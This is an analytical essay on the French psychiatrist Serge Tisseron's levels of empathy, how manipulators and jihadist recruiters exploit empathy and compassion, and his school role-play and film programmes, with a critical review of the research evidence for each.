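# Serge Tisseron on empathy, manipulation and the traps of compassion

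## The two books and Tisseron's levels of empathy

Serge Tisseron, a French psychiatrist and psychoanalyst born in 1948, disputes the common view that empathy is a good thing, close to kindness or altruism. He divides empathy into levels and argues that the lowest is as useful to a manipulator as to someone who wants to help. This level is roughly what people usually mean by empathy, the ability to identify with what another person feels. His writing on empathy draws on much of his earlier work, which dealt with shame, trauma, family secrets and the effect of screens on children.

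### The two books

Albin Michel published *Empathie et manipulations: les pièges de la compassion* ("Empathy and manipulations: the traps of compassion") in April 2017. The paperback, *Empathie et manipulations* (2020), has 208 small pages. According to the publisher's summary, Tisseron warns that dishonest people exploit our empathy for suffering, extremists divert adolescents' generous idealism, new economic systems free those who mistreat others from responsibility, and profiteers use empathy to get rich. He asks readers to examine their own good intentions critically. *Le programme « Pocket films pour l'empathie »*, an extract from the book, focuses on adolescents. It discusses jihadist recruitment and a workshop in which young people make short films with their phones.

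Tisseron was already writing about the darker side of empathy in 2010. *L'empathie au coeur du jeu social* gave the second of its ten chapters to control (*emprise*, the drive to dominate another person) as the opponent of empathy, and the last to institutions that attack it. In 2017, however, the magazine *L'école des parents* presented *The excesses of empathy* as a return to the subject, this time to analyse what can go wrong. The magazine also called the 2010 book "the first French book on empathy", although Alain Berthoz and Gérard Jorland had edited a French volume called *L'empathie* in 2004.

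The other book is Tisseron's *L'empathie* (2024), a short survey published as number 4271 in Que sais-je?, a long-running French series of pocket introductions. The first edition is dated 13 February 2024. *The boat of empathies* (Labourdette, 2026), by Benoît Labourdette, who runs film workshops with Tisseron, gives "2007-2024". But 2007 would put the survey three years before the book that opened Tisseron's work on the subject, and the bookseller's record lists the 2024 volume as a first edition. The survey aims to clear up misunderstandings about whether empathy is really a matter of feeling other people's emotions, whether animals are capable of it, and how it can contribute to burnout or turn into manipulation.

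### Empathy, sympathy and compassion

Tisseron uses several familiar words in a sense of his own. Tisseron (2014), in *Plaidoyer pour une psychanalyse empathique*, defined them while urging fellow analysts to give up a cold and distant manner with their patients. Sympathy, in this vocabulary, means sharing another person's emotions together with their values, aims and ideals, as a political sympathiser does. Compassion centres on suffering. It presupposes a victim and someone who takes the victim's side against a hostile force, and its main danger, for Tisseron, is that it leaves little room for reciprocity and sometimes brings a feeling of superiority with it. (Buddhist writers use the word in a much wider sense, which covers most of what Tisseron calls empathy.)

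Identification is harder to separate from empathy. Tisseron lists it among the things that empathy is not, but a few pages later gives "empathic identification" as another name for the first level of empathy. The two statements are consistent only if identification is one part of empathy and never the whole, which seems to be what he means. Altruism differs from empathy because it lies in what people do. Tisseron writes in *Del buen uso de la empatía, con el corazón y el espíritu* that someone may feel empathy for refugees and still not be an altruist, which would require helping them.

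Tisseron's main example is *Intouchables*, the 2011 film by Éric Toledano and Olivier Nakache. Philippe, a wealthy man paralysed in all four limbs, needs someone to feed him, massage him, take him out and watch over him day and night. One candidate, a rebellious young Black man named Driss, shocks the audience at first by showing him no pity. Philippe hires him for this reason, since Tisseron thinks nothing is more unbearable to a disabled person than pity. Driss shows empathy instead. He treats Philippe as somebody who can joke, desire and answer back, and he lets Philippe affect him in turn. Their relationship is far from symmetrical, since Driss is poor and able-bodied, but each man gives and receives, and Tisseron wants to distinguish this reciprocity from equality.

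The example is clear, but it is fictional and doesn't show how disabled people in general regard pity. Tisseron concedes that the film, meant to please everyone, ignores the social and economic side of disability. This omission matters because Philippe's money lets him choose a carer who suits him.

### Direct empathy

In 2010 Tisseron proposed widening the word "empathy" to cover everything a full relationship requires, and speaking of "empathies" in the plural. He arranged them in three levels.

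Direct empathy, the lowest level, is the capacity to change one's point of view without losing oneself in the new one. Its emotional part is imagining what one might feel in another person's place and partly feeling it. This appears during the first year of life, when a baby begins to tell itself apart from other people. Before that there is only contagion, as when one infant's crying sets off another's. The cognitive part, which psychologists call theory of mind, is the ability to represent what the other person thinks and believes. Tisseron says it appears at about four and a half years old.

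The two parts normally work together, so that someone who understands another's point of view also feels something of it. This link seems to be missing in the people we call psychopaths, who can use their understanding of others to exploit them. Tisseron adds that any child can inhibit empathy from the age of seven. He therefore sees the practical problem as less about explaining how empathy develops than about explaining which social reasons lead people to switch it off.

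In the 2014 account, direct empathy has a neurophysiological basis and is present in everyone except in cases of autism. It does not require us to recognise the other as human. As evidence, Tisseron points out that people identify with the heroes of novels and cartoons.

### Reciprocal empathy and the moral choice

At the second level, reciprocal empathy, I put myself in your place and also accept that you may put yourself in mine, have access to my inner life, understand what I understand and feel what I feel. This requires direct contact and the small signals by which people acknowledge each other, such as a smile or a returned glance. Tisseron holds that withholding these signals denies the other person's existence.

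Reciprocal empathy involves granting other people three things that I claim for myself: self-esteem, the possibility of loving and being loved, and the same rights. The list has a clinical origin. In Tisseron's account, severe trauma breaks a person's self-esteem, their confidence that those close to them still love them, and their sense of belonging to a community. An assault victim may feel degraded, then wonder whether their spouse will still love them, and in the worst cases feel expelled from humanity. Tisseron thinks reciprocal empathy can bring a traumatised person back among others because it addresses each of these injuries.

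Tisseron compares the three components with the German philosopher Axel Honneth's theory of recognition, which distinguishes recognition through love, law and culture. Love and law match their components well, but culture matches self-esteem less closely. Cultural recognition, as Tisseron summarises it, depends on what people contribute to their community's values, whereas the self-esteem that one person grants another in reciprocal empathy does not depend on any contribution. The comparison gives the scheme some philosophical support, but Honneth did not develop his theory to describe a stage of empathy.

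Tisseron calls this level a moral choice because identifying with someone does not in itself commit me to treating them as a person. I can also identify with a cartoon hero, who is only a drawing, so treating someone as a person requires something more from me. He later compared empathy to a ship and this level to its upper structure, which the ship does not need to float and which only shows that human beings live on board.

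The argument shows that direct empathy can operate without recognition, but not that recognition is a decision rather than another capacity that some upbringings foster and others stunt. Tisseron leans towards the capacity view in his later texts. In *Del buen uso de la empatía*, he writes that many people hesitate at this threshold and that education has to encourage them to cross it. One can still call recognition moral, because a person who has the capacity may refuse to use it, but the contrast between a biological first level and a freely chosen second one is too sharp.

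### Intersubjective empathy

The highest level is intersubjective empathy, which Tisseron also calls mutual empathy. I accept that you may tell me something about myself that I did not know, and I let the discovery change me. Tisseron traces the wish for this to the baby who looks for approval in its mother's eyes, and thinks the wish lasts a lifetime.

This level draws most on clinical practice. Tisseron's model for psychoanalysis is companionship, a term he takes from teaching and from online games, where experienced players help beginners improve. Analyst and patient each arrive with an image of the person they expect to meet, and each has to revise it. A patient who could accept nothing new about himself would get little from therapy, and an analyst who could learn nothing from the patient would be the distant figure that the 2014 article criticises. The case for ranking this capacity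 above the others is weaker outside therapy, because many decent relationships involve no discoveries about oneself.

### From the pyramid to the boat

Tisseron first presented the levels as a pyramid, in 2010, then replaced it with a boat to stress that empathy is a process in motion. Labourdette dates the change to 2014, but Tisseron dates it to 2013 and refers to his collective volume of that year, *Subjectivation et empathie dans les mondes numériques*. In the 2014 article, direct empathy is the keel, reciprocal empathy the structure above it and intersubjective empathy the funnel.

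In *Del buen uso de la empatía*, written after 2015, Tisseron added a third component to direct empathy, alongside the emotional and cognitive ones. He calls it "mature empathy", a term he takes from the developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman, and explains the need for it with a fable about three teenage girls. Elsa is looking forward to a strawberry cake. Miki sees that Elsa is happy and understands why, so the emotional and cognitive components are both working, but she then tells Elsa that the cake is disgusting and that not even a dog would want it. Lilou dislikes the cake just as much, but says that if she liked it as Elsa does, she would be just as happy. Miki could only imagine herself eating the cake, while Lilou imagined being someone who enjoys it. The 2014 definition of emotional empathy, as what I would feel in your place, does not distinguish between Miki and Lilou, but mature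 empathy does.

The same text introduced self-empathy, the ability to recognise and accept one's own emotions and thoughts, including unwelcome ones. Tisseron argues that people who cannot do this tend to project what they dislike in themselves onto others, especially strangers.

The child psychiatrist Marie-Noëlle Clément, who works with Tisseron, presented the most recent version in 2025, and Labourdette redrew it. This version adds concern for the other, as when a two-year-old hands a toy to a crying adult, and replaces mature empathy with the control of emotions.

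| Component | 2014 article | *Del buen uso de la empatía* | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | first year | first year | about one |
| Concern for the other | absent | absent | about two |
| Cognitive empathy | about four and a half | about four and a half | about four |
| Mature empathy, later control of emotions | absent | from eight | nine or ten |
| Self-empathy | absent | present, no age | present, no age |
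| Reciprocal empathy | present, no age | present, no age | present, no age |
| Intersubjective empathy | present, no age | present, no age | present, no age |

In 2014, Tisseron treated the lowest level of empathy as biologically guaranteed in almost everyone. In the 2025 version, its components develop only in a sufficiently caring environment, and adversity can damage them. This change matters more than the extra compartments. He had already moved in this direction when he described threatened children who learn to sort all faces into two groups, the plainly reassuring and the rest. The upper levels still depend on surroundings too, so the hull and the deck now differ only in how much they depend on them.

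The 2024 survey belongs to the later stage, since Labourdette writes that Tisseron took up and developed the whole model there. It is less clear where *Empathie et manipulations* belongs. In the extract, Tisseron speaks of empathy for oneself, reciprocity and changing one's emotional point of view. The first and last are terms from the enlarged boat, which suggests, but does not prove, that the 2017 book already relied on it.

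### How firm are the foundations?

Research supports Tisseron's early ages fairly well. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011), by Ronit Roth-Hanania, Maayan Davidov and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, found that babies of eight to ten months already showed concern at another person's distress, while attempts to help became common only in the second year. This fits Tisseron's date for emotional empathy. It also suggests that concern begins well before age two, and that handing the crying adult a toy marks the start of helping.

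The usual test of theory of mind is a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 studies of such tasks and found that children answered correctly about half the time at three years and eight months, and about three quarters of the time a year later. Tisseron's figure of four and a half is therefore reasonable for when the ability is secure, but late for when it first appears. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that infants of fifteen months looked longer when an actor searched in a place that did not fit the actor's false belief, but later attempts to replicate such findings in infants have had mixed results.

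Tisseron's evidence for the later ages is weaker. He describes a critical window between eight and twelve for learning to change emotional perspective, and cites a 1985 experiment in which Barbara Wilson and Joanne Cantor compared how preschoolers and children of nine to eleven reacted to a frightened television character. A difference between these groups is evidence of development, but it cannot show that a window closes at twelve.

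Tisseron's animal evidence needs correcting. He writes, without giving a reference, that a bonobo will stop pressing a lever for food when it discovers that each press shocks a bonobo in the next cage. The well-known experiment of this kind used rhesus macaques. Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris reported in 1964 that most of their monkeys avoided a chain that delivered food to them and a shock to another monkey, and one went twelve days without pulling. Tisseron's second example, an ape that pretends to look for bananas in the wrong place to keep the ones it has found, resembles what Emil Menzel observed in chimpanzees in the 1970s.

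Apart from the difficulty with the species, the experiment leaves open whether the monkey puts itself in the other's place. A macaque may stop pulling because it finds its neighbour's screams and struggles unpleasant. That would be emotional contagion, which Tisseron excludes from empathy because it requires no distinction between self and other. The experiment does show that another animal's pain can outweigh hunger.

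Lelorain and Fontesse (2021), in *Empathie et déshumanisation en milieu médical*, note that psychologists have no agreed definition of empathy and cite a review that found 43. Most definitions include an emotional and a cognitive dimension, which together make up Tisseron's direct empathy. Some add a motivation to relieve suffering or the ability to regulate one's own distress, and these correspond closely to the two newest parts of the hull.

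The philosopher Élisabeth Pacherie, in a chapter of the volume that Berthoz and Jorland edited in 2004, ranked empathy by how much one understands of another's emotion: which emotion it is, then what it is about, then why the person has it. All of these degrees fall within Tisseron's first level. Somebody could reach the highest of them, knowing exactly what you fear and why, and still refuse you any access to their own mind. Tisseron's upper levels measure how far a person will let empathy be mutual, though he acknowledges that other vocabulary could describe the same facts. Findings about "empathy" in the psychological literature therefore bear mostly on his first level and do little to confirm or refute what he says about the upper ones.

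## How empathy and compassion are exploited

Manipulating someone takes only direct empathy, the lowest level of Tisseron's scheme. *Le jeu des trois figures* (2024), the guide to a role-playing game that Tisseron devised for schools, compares direct empathy to a boat's finished hull, which is neutral because it can carry either cannons and missile launchers or food for people in need. Tolerance and altruism prevail only if a person goes further and accepts reciprocity.

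### Understanding without feeling

A manipulator has to know what other people believe and want, but does not have to share their feelings, and can manipulate them more easily without doing so. In *Del buen uso de la empatía*, Tisseron therefore calls cognitive empathy a formidable tool of manipulation when it develops without an emotional basis. In a later episode of his fable about the strawberry cake, Miki wants to laugh at Elsa at a birthday party that Elsa would rather avoid, so she promises her plenty of the cake. The trap depends on Miki knowing exactly how much Elsa loves the cake and not minding how she will feel afterwards. Psychopaths are the usual example of such manipulation, but Tisseron is more interested in everyone else, and he tells readers who think only psychopaths behave like this to ask teenagers about their daily intrigues.

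People who feel for others can also switch the feeling off. Tisseron describes an office where male colleagues constantly make misogynistic jokes at one woman's expense. The narrator disapproves, but secretly prefers that the tension of the job fall on her rather than on him. He understands her humiliation but lacks the courage to look different from the others and risk losing their affection.

Manipulators usually use cold, cognitive empathy to exploit their victims' emotional empathy. Tisseron discusses both kinds under the same heading, although evidence that manipulators read people well has no bearing on whether warm-hearted people are easy to manipulate.

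### Where the wish for control comes from

Tisseron, as Labourdette summarises him, traces the urge to control others to early childhood, when the fear of being manipulated and the wish to manipulate develop together. The more children fear manipulation, the more they try to manipulate others first. Children whose privacy and personal tastes were respected early on develop less of this fear, while those whose families tried to control them come to dominate others more easily.

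The 2014 article describes a similar childhood from a clinical perspective. Some parents respond to a child's distress in ways that miss the point, or try to make the child adopt feelings that are not its own. According to Tisseron, the child then learns to hide its emotions and may conclude that it is worthless or, worse, that the other person has sadistic intentions towards it. Someone who expects sadism has an obvious motive for keeping control. This is a plausible account of an analyst's patients, but it starts from adults in difficulty and works backwards, so it cannot show how many children of controlling parents grow up to control others, or how many become merely wary.

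According to Tisseron, insecurity also narrows empathy to people who are close to us or resemble us in appearance, language or religion. Experiments show that empathy is selective. *Sympathy-Empathy and the Radicalization of Young People* (Lavenne-Collot, Dissaux et al., 2022) reviews one in which observers' brains responded less to the pain of a person who had behaved unfairly, at least when the observers were men. In another, participants attributed less pain to people with AIDS the more they blamed them for their infection. But neither experiment manipulated the observers' sense of security, so neither tested Tisseron's claim that insecurity narrows empathy.

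### Four kinds of exploitation

The publisher's summary of *Empathie et manipulations* lists four abuses: extremists drawing in adolescents, dishonest appeals to pity, profiteering, and economic systems that excuse mistreatment. The published extract gives a worked example of only the first. The best illustrations of the other three come from other writers.

*Encombrante et inévitable compassion en gestion* (Bouilloud, 2018), a study of compassion in management, opens with a comic case of dishonesty from Daniel Pennac's novel *Au bonheur des ogres*. Benjamin Malaussène works in a department store as a "technical inspector", but his real job is to be pitied. When a customer complains, Malaussène's manager threatens to sack him on the spot. The customer, horrified at the harm the complaint is about to do, withdraws it and settles for a replacement. The customer's compassion would be appropriate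 if the scene were real, and a cleverer or kinder customer would be deceived too.

Bouilloud also cites Tisseron's book for the idea that some people can profit financially from compassion for the misfortunes of others. Bouilloud's own examples are "charity business" and the advertisements in which aid organisations seek donations after a famine or a disaster. An appeal that shows hungry people in order to feed them exploits nobody, but it becomes profiteering when much of the money goes elsewhere, even if the advertisement contains no false statements.

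Compassion also depends on the mood of the time. Bouilloud reports that, according to the sociologist Serge Paugam, poverty in France aroused compassion in the 1980s, when the state created a minimum income, but later attracted blame. Paugam attributes the change to a better job market, which made people less indulgent towards the unemployed. Compassion fell even though the poor were no less poor, so anyone able to influence how the public explains a misfortune can influence how much compassion it receives, and can withhold compassion as well as exploit it.

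The claim about economic systems is the hardest to assess, because neither the summary nor the extract identifies one. Bouilloud's work suggests a possible case. Some management writers now present compassion as a skill, in which a manager notices an employee's suffering, feels it, acts, and then enjoys the sense of having done some good. Bouilloud takes the insistence on compassion as a sign that it does not come naturally at work. A company could encourage its managers to comfort exhausted staff while leaving the workload unchanged, without anyone having to take responsibility for the exhaustion. This would fit the publisher's phrase, though Tisseron may have meant something quite different.

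### The recruitment of young jihadists

Tisseron points out that extremism has always tempted adolescents, citing the self-styled revolutionary movements of the 1960s to 1980s in Germany, Italy and France. He sees new causes in the West's apparent loss of faith in its own values, in the fear of economic insecurity and, for the children of exiles, in their families' failure to integrate. The Islamic State group, known in French as Daesh, then added its own ways of manipulating empathy.

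The group first used images of massacres that lingered over the mutilated bodies of children, victims of bombing. These images inflamed the emotional empathy of the most fragile viewers, which the group then exploited. It also offered lost adolescents many people online who were ready to listen to their complaints. These listeners created what Tisseron calls an illusion of empathic complicity and turned the adolescents who confided in them into submissive recruits. The illusion resembles Tisseron's second level of empathy, except that the recruiter never really lets the adolescent into his own mind.

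The adolescent then joins a group that presents its cause as noble and altruistic. Until now he has coped with feeling excluded and worthless by seeing himself as a victim. The group offers him the more exciting role of avenger. Compassion in Tisseron's sense involves both a victim and a hostile force, which helps explain the change. A recruit who identifies with the bombed children already has an enemy, and can see violence against that enemy as help for the children.

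### Pre-radicalisation

Tisseron thinks jihadism can seduce only those who want to be seduced. He proposes the term "pre-radicalisation" for a state of mind that is distinct from radicalisation but may lead to it if nobody intervenes. Its main feature is extreme difficulty in forming one's own point of view. It combines unrealistic self-esteem fixed on idealised images, trouble with empathic exchange, and an inability to see one's life as a continuous story within a family and a society. Tisseron thinks it mostly affects children from disadvantaged families that have gone through a major cultural break, though he finds it in many others too. Nobody took an interest in what these children had to tell, so they saw no reason to take an interest in the stories in books, and many read and write badly.

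Conspiracy theories appeal to believers for two reasons, and the loneliest people are the first to succumb. The theories give one simple explanation for things as unrelated as the building of the pyramids, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the development of robotics, which spares believers the work of understanding each. They also suggest that a single mind is behind everything, so believers feel they were expected, as new members of a community that is more powerful because it is invisible. Spreading the theory then gives their lives a purpose.

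Petty criminal gangs give their members an identity more bluntly, by assigning each one a place. Tisseron describes them as systems of organised persecution, in which each member puts up with bullying from those above him and gains the right to bully others, inside the gang or outside it. A jihadist group offers the same certainty but adds a transcendent meaning, strict rules, and companions who constantly remind the recruit of those rules.

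This portrait does not fit all the young people Tisseron wants to explain. He also says that jihadists attracted adolescents nobody would have suspected, and the publisher's summary mentions their generous idealism. A boy who can barely read, believes in a world conspiracy and belongs to a gang would probably have worried his teachers already. Lavenne-Collot and colleagues report that many radicalised young people, especially girls, had done humanitarian work or planned a career in medicine or social care, and that Islamic State recruiters looked for such people. Pictures of wounded children may have moved these idealists more easily than they moved the isolated gang member.

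It is also unclear how much influence the recruiters have. In *Del buen uso de la empatía*, Tisseron denies that conditioning makes these adolescents give up their critical sense. He thinks they look for a cause that will justify their habit of seeing the world from one side, and that radical movements only exploit a habit parents or teachers instilled, sometimes in the name of quite different politics. As evidence, he says that dictatorships always provide intensive one-sided education between the ages of eight and twelve, and that it is easier to turn a fanatic into a fierce defender of the opposing cause than into a moderate. The dictatorships' choice of age reflects their beliefs about children, which may be wrong. If Tisseron is right, though, the manipulation of empathy explains why an adolescent joined one movement rather than another, but does much less to explain why he was ready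 to join one.

*Radicalisation et emprise mentale*, an article on radicalisation and mental control, takes a more moderate view of the recruiters' power. Some jihadist recruits, probably the most vulnerable, fell under mental control, but others did not. Manipulation would then explain part of jihadist recruitment, but not why some people joined knowingly.

### Television and toddlers

Tisseron suggests that too much television in early childhood could be one of several causes of pre-radicalisation. Each hour toddlers spend in front of a screen leaves less time for play and for the exchanges of glances that teach them to take an interest in faces.

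His evidence is a Canadian study, *Prospective associations between televiewing at toddlerhood and later self-reported social impairment* (Pagani, Lévesque-Seck and Fitzpatrick, 2016), which used data on 991 girls and 1,006 boys from Quebec born in 1997 or 1998. Parents reported how much television their children watched at age two. At thirteen, the children rated their own difficulties with other pupils. After adjustment for individual and family differences, each additional hour of viewing was associated with an increase of 0.11 standard deviations in bullying by peers, 0.10 in social isolation, 0.09 in proactive aggression (unprovoked aggression used to get something) and 0.06 in antisocial behaviour. All four associations were statistically reliable but small.

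Tisseron mentions bullying, the outcome with the largest figure, only in a footnote, although it would have suited his argument that future recruits see themselves as victims. A greater problem is that Pagani and colleagues' four outcomes include neither empathy nor extremism. Most isolated or aggressive thirteen-year-olds never have contact with a terrorist group, and a cohort of two thousand would contain too few who did to study.

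An observational study also cannot establish that television caused the difficulties, because researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. *A Review of Evidence on the Role of Digital Technology* notes that links between television and children's cognitive development often nearly disappear once researchers take the household into account. The links that Pagani and colleagues found remained after such an adjustment, and they concern social life, so this finding applies to them less directly. Children's difficulties may also lead to more television. According to *The negative effects of new screens on the cognitive functions*, parents are more likely to put difficult children in front of a screen to calm them. A toddler who was already hard to manage might watch more television at two and get on badly with classmates at thirteen, even if television had little effect.

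The same review of digital technology raises a more awkward point for Tisseron. If television harms children by taking time from better activities, the harm should depend on what they would otherwise be doing. Television is associated with worse results among children who would have spent the time in rich exchanges with their parents, and with better results among children who lack such exchanges. In poor or immigrant households, educational programmes are even associated with better language. Yet Tisseron applies the argument about lost time mainly to disadvantaged families with a broken cultural history, where by his own account nobody was listening to the child.

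### Too little empathy or too much?

Terrorists kill strangers in large numbers, so a lack of empathy seems the natural explanation. Lavenne-Collot and colleagues, who work mostly in French child psychiatry, argue that this is true of only some radicalised young people. They distinguish three paths. Some lacked empathy from the start and needed only a justification for violence. Others had normal empathy but suppressed it or became hardened, for instance by watching propaganda again and again. In the remaining group, emotional sharing with their own side grows stronger while the ability to see things from the other side's position weakens. (The review calls this emotional sharing "sympathy", which is not Tisseron's sense of the word.)

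In the extract, images inflame the empathy of adolescents who supposedly have trouble with empathy. The combination of strong feeling and weak perspective-taking resolves this apparent contradiction, since they can feel intensely for victims on their own side and still be unable to imagine how an opponent sees things. The review also supports Tisseron's account of the online listeners. Recruiters show considerable cognitive empathy, fitting their message to each target, and young people find it soothing to feel understood and no longer alone with their uncertainty. The two sources are not entirely independent, since Michel Botbol, who co-wrote the review, also led a 2014 book on empathy that Tisseron cites.

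Direct tests are scarce. The review describes an experiment in which Yoder and colleagues showed Islamic State propaganda to 238 adults while recording the electrical activity of their brains. Some clips told heroic stories and others told of martyrdom for the group. People with more empathy became more absorbed in the stories, as Tisseron would expect. But they preferred the heroic stories, which promised personal glory. This preference fits the attraction of becoming an avenger better than pity for victims. The participants were adults watching videos in a study, and finding a clip appealing is very different from leaving for Syria. Lavenne-Collot and colleagues present their model of strong feeling and weak perspective-taking as a hypothesis that still needs specific research.

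Their review also suggests another explanation for the power of the images. Seeing someone suffer can produce personal distress, an unpleasant state that people want to end for their own sake and that is not linked to helping in adolescents. Physical pain provokes it more than psychological pain does, so images of mutilated bodies are likely to cause it. Joining a movement that promises to punish those responsible might then be a way of feeling better. The review states that adopting radical views reduces such distress, but the study it cites concerned religious belief in patients with brain lesions, which is weak support for a claim about teenagers. If the explanation is right, in some recruits Daesh exploited something closer to emotional contagion, which Tisseron does not count as empathy.

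## Is compassion the problem, and can reciprocity be taught?

If images of wounded children attract recruits by distressing them, it matters whether those viewers could have felt something else. The psychologist Paul Bloom, the neuroscientist Tania Singer and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard would all suggest compassion, but Tisseron warns against it.

### Three views of compassion

Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what other people feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal disease who was on a waiting list for treatment. Those who tried to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.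 Bloom also thinks sharing pain contributes to cruelty, because people who feel a victim's suffering often want to punish someone for it. He prefers compassion, meaning care for people's welfare without mirroring their feelings, and he wants reasoning to decide who receives it.

Singer and Ricard are more concerned with what happens to the helper. In 2007, at Singer's request, Ricard lay in a brain scanner and tried to share the suffering of neglected orphans he had seen in a documentary, without moving on to compassion. He was soon exhausted. He recovered when he switched to compassion, a warm concern for the children and a wish to help them. Singer calls the exhausting state empathic distress, and thinks that it, rather than compassion, causes what nurses and carers call "compassion fatigue".

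Tisseron agrees that emotional empathy can overwhelm people, particularly when it focuses on suffering. But he thinks the trap of compassion is its lack of reciprocity, and the remedy is a fuller empathy that includes reciprocity. In *Del buen uso de la empatía*, he complains that people who want to condemn empathy first reduce it to feeling, just as someone who wants to drown his dog claims it has rabies. He does not mention Bloom, who defines empathy just as narrowly. The complaint would be only partly fair to Bloom, though, because he discusses cognitive empathy separately and, like Tisseron, considers it as useful to crooks as to kind people.

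### A dispute partly about words

What Bloom and Singer call empathy is close to Tisseron's emotional empathy, and all three think it is insufficient on its own. Tisseron comes closer to agreeing with them in the 2014 article, where he describes researchers who, following the biologist Francisco Varela, look to neuroscience to confirm the benefits of Tibetan Buddhist exercises. He writes that they use "empathy" only for the emotional component and "compassion" for everything else in his scheme (cognitive, reciprocal and intersubjective empathy). Readers who prefer their vocabulary can adopt it by changing only a few words of his account.

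This concession goes too far. Compassion as Singer defines it, concern for someone's suffering and a wish to relieve it, does not require the sufferer to respond, whereas reciprocal empathy does. A meditator can practise compassion alone, towards a stranger or an enemy.

The real disagreement is therefore whether someone can help well without giving the other person a say. A surgeon can treat an unconscious accident victim without consulting them, and a donor can pay for mosquito nets without meeting the families who sleep under them, although the nets work only if the families choose to hang them up. Bloom's reasoned compassion suits such cases, in which the need is obvious and the main question is how to help the most people. Other help depends more on what the recipient wants. A carer could wash and feed Philippe, the paralysed man in *Intouchables*, well and still make his life miserable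 by never asking him how he would like to spend it.

We can consult people without letting them into our inner lives. Good help often requires the equal rights that belong to reciprocal empathy, but outside close relationships it seldom requires the openness. We need this distinction to make sense of Tisseron's own texts. In 2014 he tied reciprocal empathy to direct contact, but in *Del buen uso de la empatía* he credits it with extending our concern to migrants we have never met. Only the recognition of rights can extend that far. On the treatment of strangers, Tisseron is close to Bloom, since both want us to follow a principle rather than the strength of our feelings.

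Tisseron's argument is stronger for long relationships. He argues that reciprocity keeps either person from being in the other's debt. This matters more to someone who needs care every day than to someone who receives a single donation.

### The Three Figures Game

Tisseron wants schools to encourage reciprocity, but not by preaching, which he fears would produce rigid little moralists. His main proposal is the Three Figures Game. Labourdette dates the game to 2006, while the association that promotes it gives 2007.

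Tisseron (2008), in *Le jeu de rôle à l’école maternelle*, explained the idea behind the role-play. In earlier research on violent images, he had found that children aged eleven to thirteen fell into three groups of similar size. Some came to see violence as a good way of solving problems, some saw themselves as victims and withdrew, and some wanted to rescue others. Tisseron suspected that these roles take hold early. A small child who cannot follow a fast television programme clings to the same type of character each time and gradually becomes stuck in that role.

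The game is meant to loosen it. A nursery teacher takes half a class, fewer than fifteen children, for just under an hour once or twice a week. The session has four steps:

1. The children repeat the rules. They pretend, as in the theatre, and never hurt each other; boys may play girls and girls may play boys; and everyone who joins in plays every role.
2. They suggest scenes they have seen on television, read or heard about, and agree on a story.
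3. Five or six volunteers act it out, putting their actions into words as they go, then swap places until each has been aggressor, victim and third party.
4. They talk about what they enjoyed or found difficult.

The teacher never comments on why a child finds a role hard, but makes the group keep to the agreed story. Otherwise a boy who "killed" the gangster while playing the policeman could swap roles, "kill" the policeman, and never be the victim. One boy known for aggression refused the victim's part several times. When he finally accepted it, a classmate touched his arm and he immediately cried out that he was being hurt. Tisseron concluded that the boy attacked others because he was afraid of being attacked, which fits Tisseron's wider theory about the wish for control.

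Swapping roles clearly exercises the ability to change perspective, but its link with reciprocity is weaker. A child who plays the victim learns something about how victims feel, but doesn't have to accept that the classmate he bullies may have a view of him.

### Films made with a phone

The film workshops come closer. Tisseron launched them in 2015 to protect adolescents against jihadist and other extremist propaganda, and he and Labourdette trained street educators to run them. The educator and the teenagers first talk about what they do with their phones. Each teenager then chooses an object and makes a film of one or two minutes, in a single shot, in which the object speaks. A bin complains that everyone dumps rubbish in it, and a shoe complains that nobody ever thanks it. Teenagers who would not talk about their own anger or shame can attribute it to the object.

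Later films involve the whole group. In one exercise the phone passes from hand to hand, and each teenager appears on screen while someone else improvises a voice-over of their thoughts. The teenager on screen has to let another person put themselves in his or her place, which is almost word for word Tisseron's definition of reciprocal empathy. The group then watches the films and discusses why people made different choices.

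Tisseron says the programme's success led to its renewal in 2016–17 and its extension to Saint-Denis, but neither he nor Labourdette gives any measurements of its effects. This may be a matter of principle, since Labourdette reports that Tisseron believes assessing people ruins empathy by dividing them into assessors and assessed. That is a good argument against grading teenagers during a workshop, but an outside researcher could still check whether they treat each other differently six months later.

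### Does the game work?

Tisseron himself led the first trial of the game in 2007–08, with funding from the Fondation de France. The children were four and five years old and attended three schools in and near Paris; 63 were in classes that played the game and 78 in classes that did not. In autumn and again in June, psychologists showed each child six pictures of young sheep in situations of conflict, disobedience or suffering, and recorded which sheep the child identified with. The two groups did not develop differently overall, and differed only on the picture each child liked least.

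| Response to the least-liked picture | Game classes | Comparison classes |
|---|---|---|
| Took a different role in June | 90% | 77% |
| Still aggressor or victim in June, among those who began as either | 8% | 38% |
| Fearful or avoiding the conflict, autumn to June | 22% to 35% | 18% to 17% |
| Aggressor, autumn to June | 22% to 10% | 21% to 19% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the fall in aggressors was not. With several pictures and many comparisons, a few significant results could arise by chance. Tisseron suggests that the least-liked picture matters most because it brings painful situations to mind. This is plausible, but he proposed it after the results were known.

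More than three quarters of the children in the comparison classes changed role without playing the game, so either the roles were not yet fixed or the pictures do not measure them well. Of the children who began as aggressors, 57% of those who played moved to fear or avoidance, against fewer than one in five of those who did not. Tisseron counts avoidance as progress, and for a child who used to hit people it may be. But in his earlier research, rescuers were the children who felt compassion and helped others, and about a third of the aggressors became rescuers whether or not they played.

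The teachers were more enthusiastic, reporting fewer fights, more games between boys and girls, and better integration of children who did not speak French. They had volunteered to run the game, and Tisseron acknowledges that readers might suspect them of favouring it. He replies that the statistics support them, but the picture test did not measure fighting.

*Violence interpersonnelle et empathie. Prévention par une recherche-action en milieu scolaire* (2020) tested empathy directly in 45 pupils in the last two years of a primary school in the south of France, who played the game for a year, and 60 pupils at another school, who did not. Empathy scores changed only at the school with the game. However, the two schools had differed at the start and no longer differed at the end, which can happen simply because unusually low or high scores tend to drift back towards the average. Pupils' difficulty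 in identifying and describing their own feelings fell only at the comparison school, which is the opposite of what Tisseron would expect, since he considers self-empathy part of the foundation for empathy with others. Self-esteem did not change significantly.

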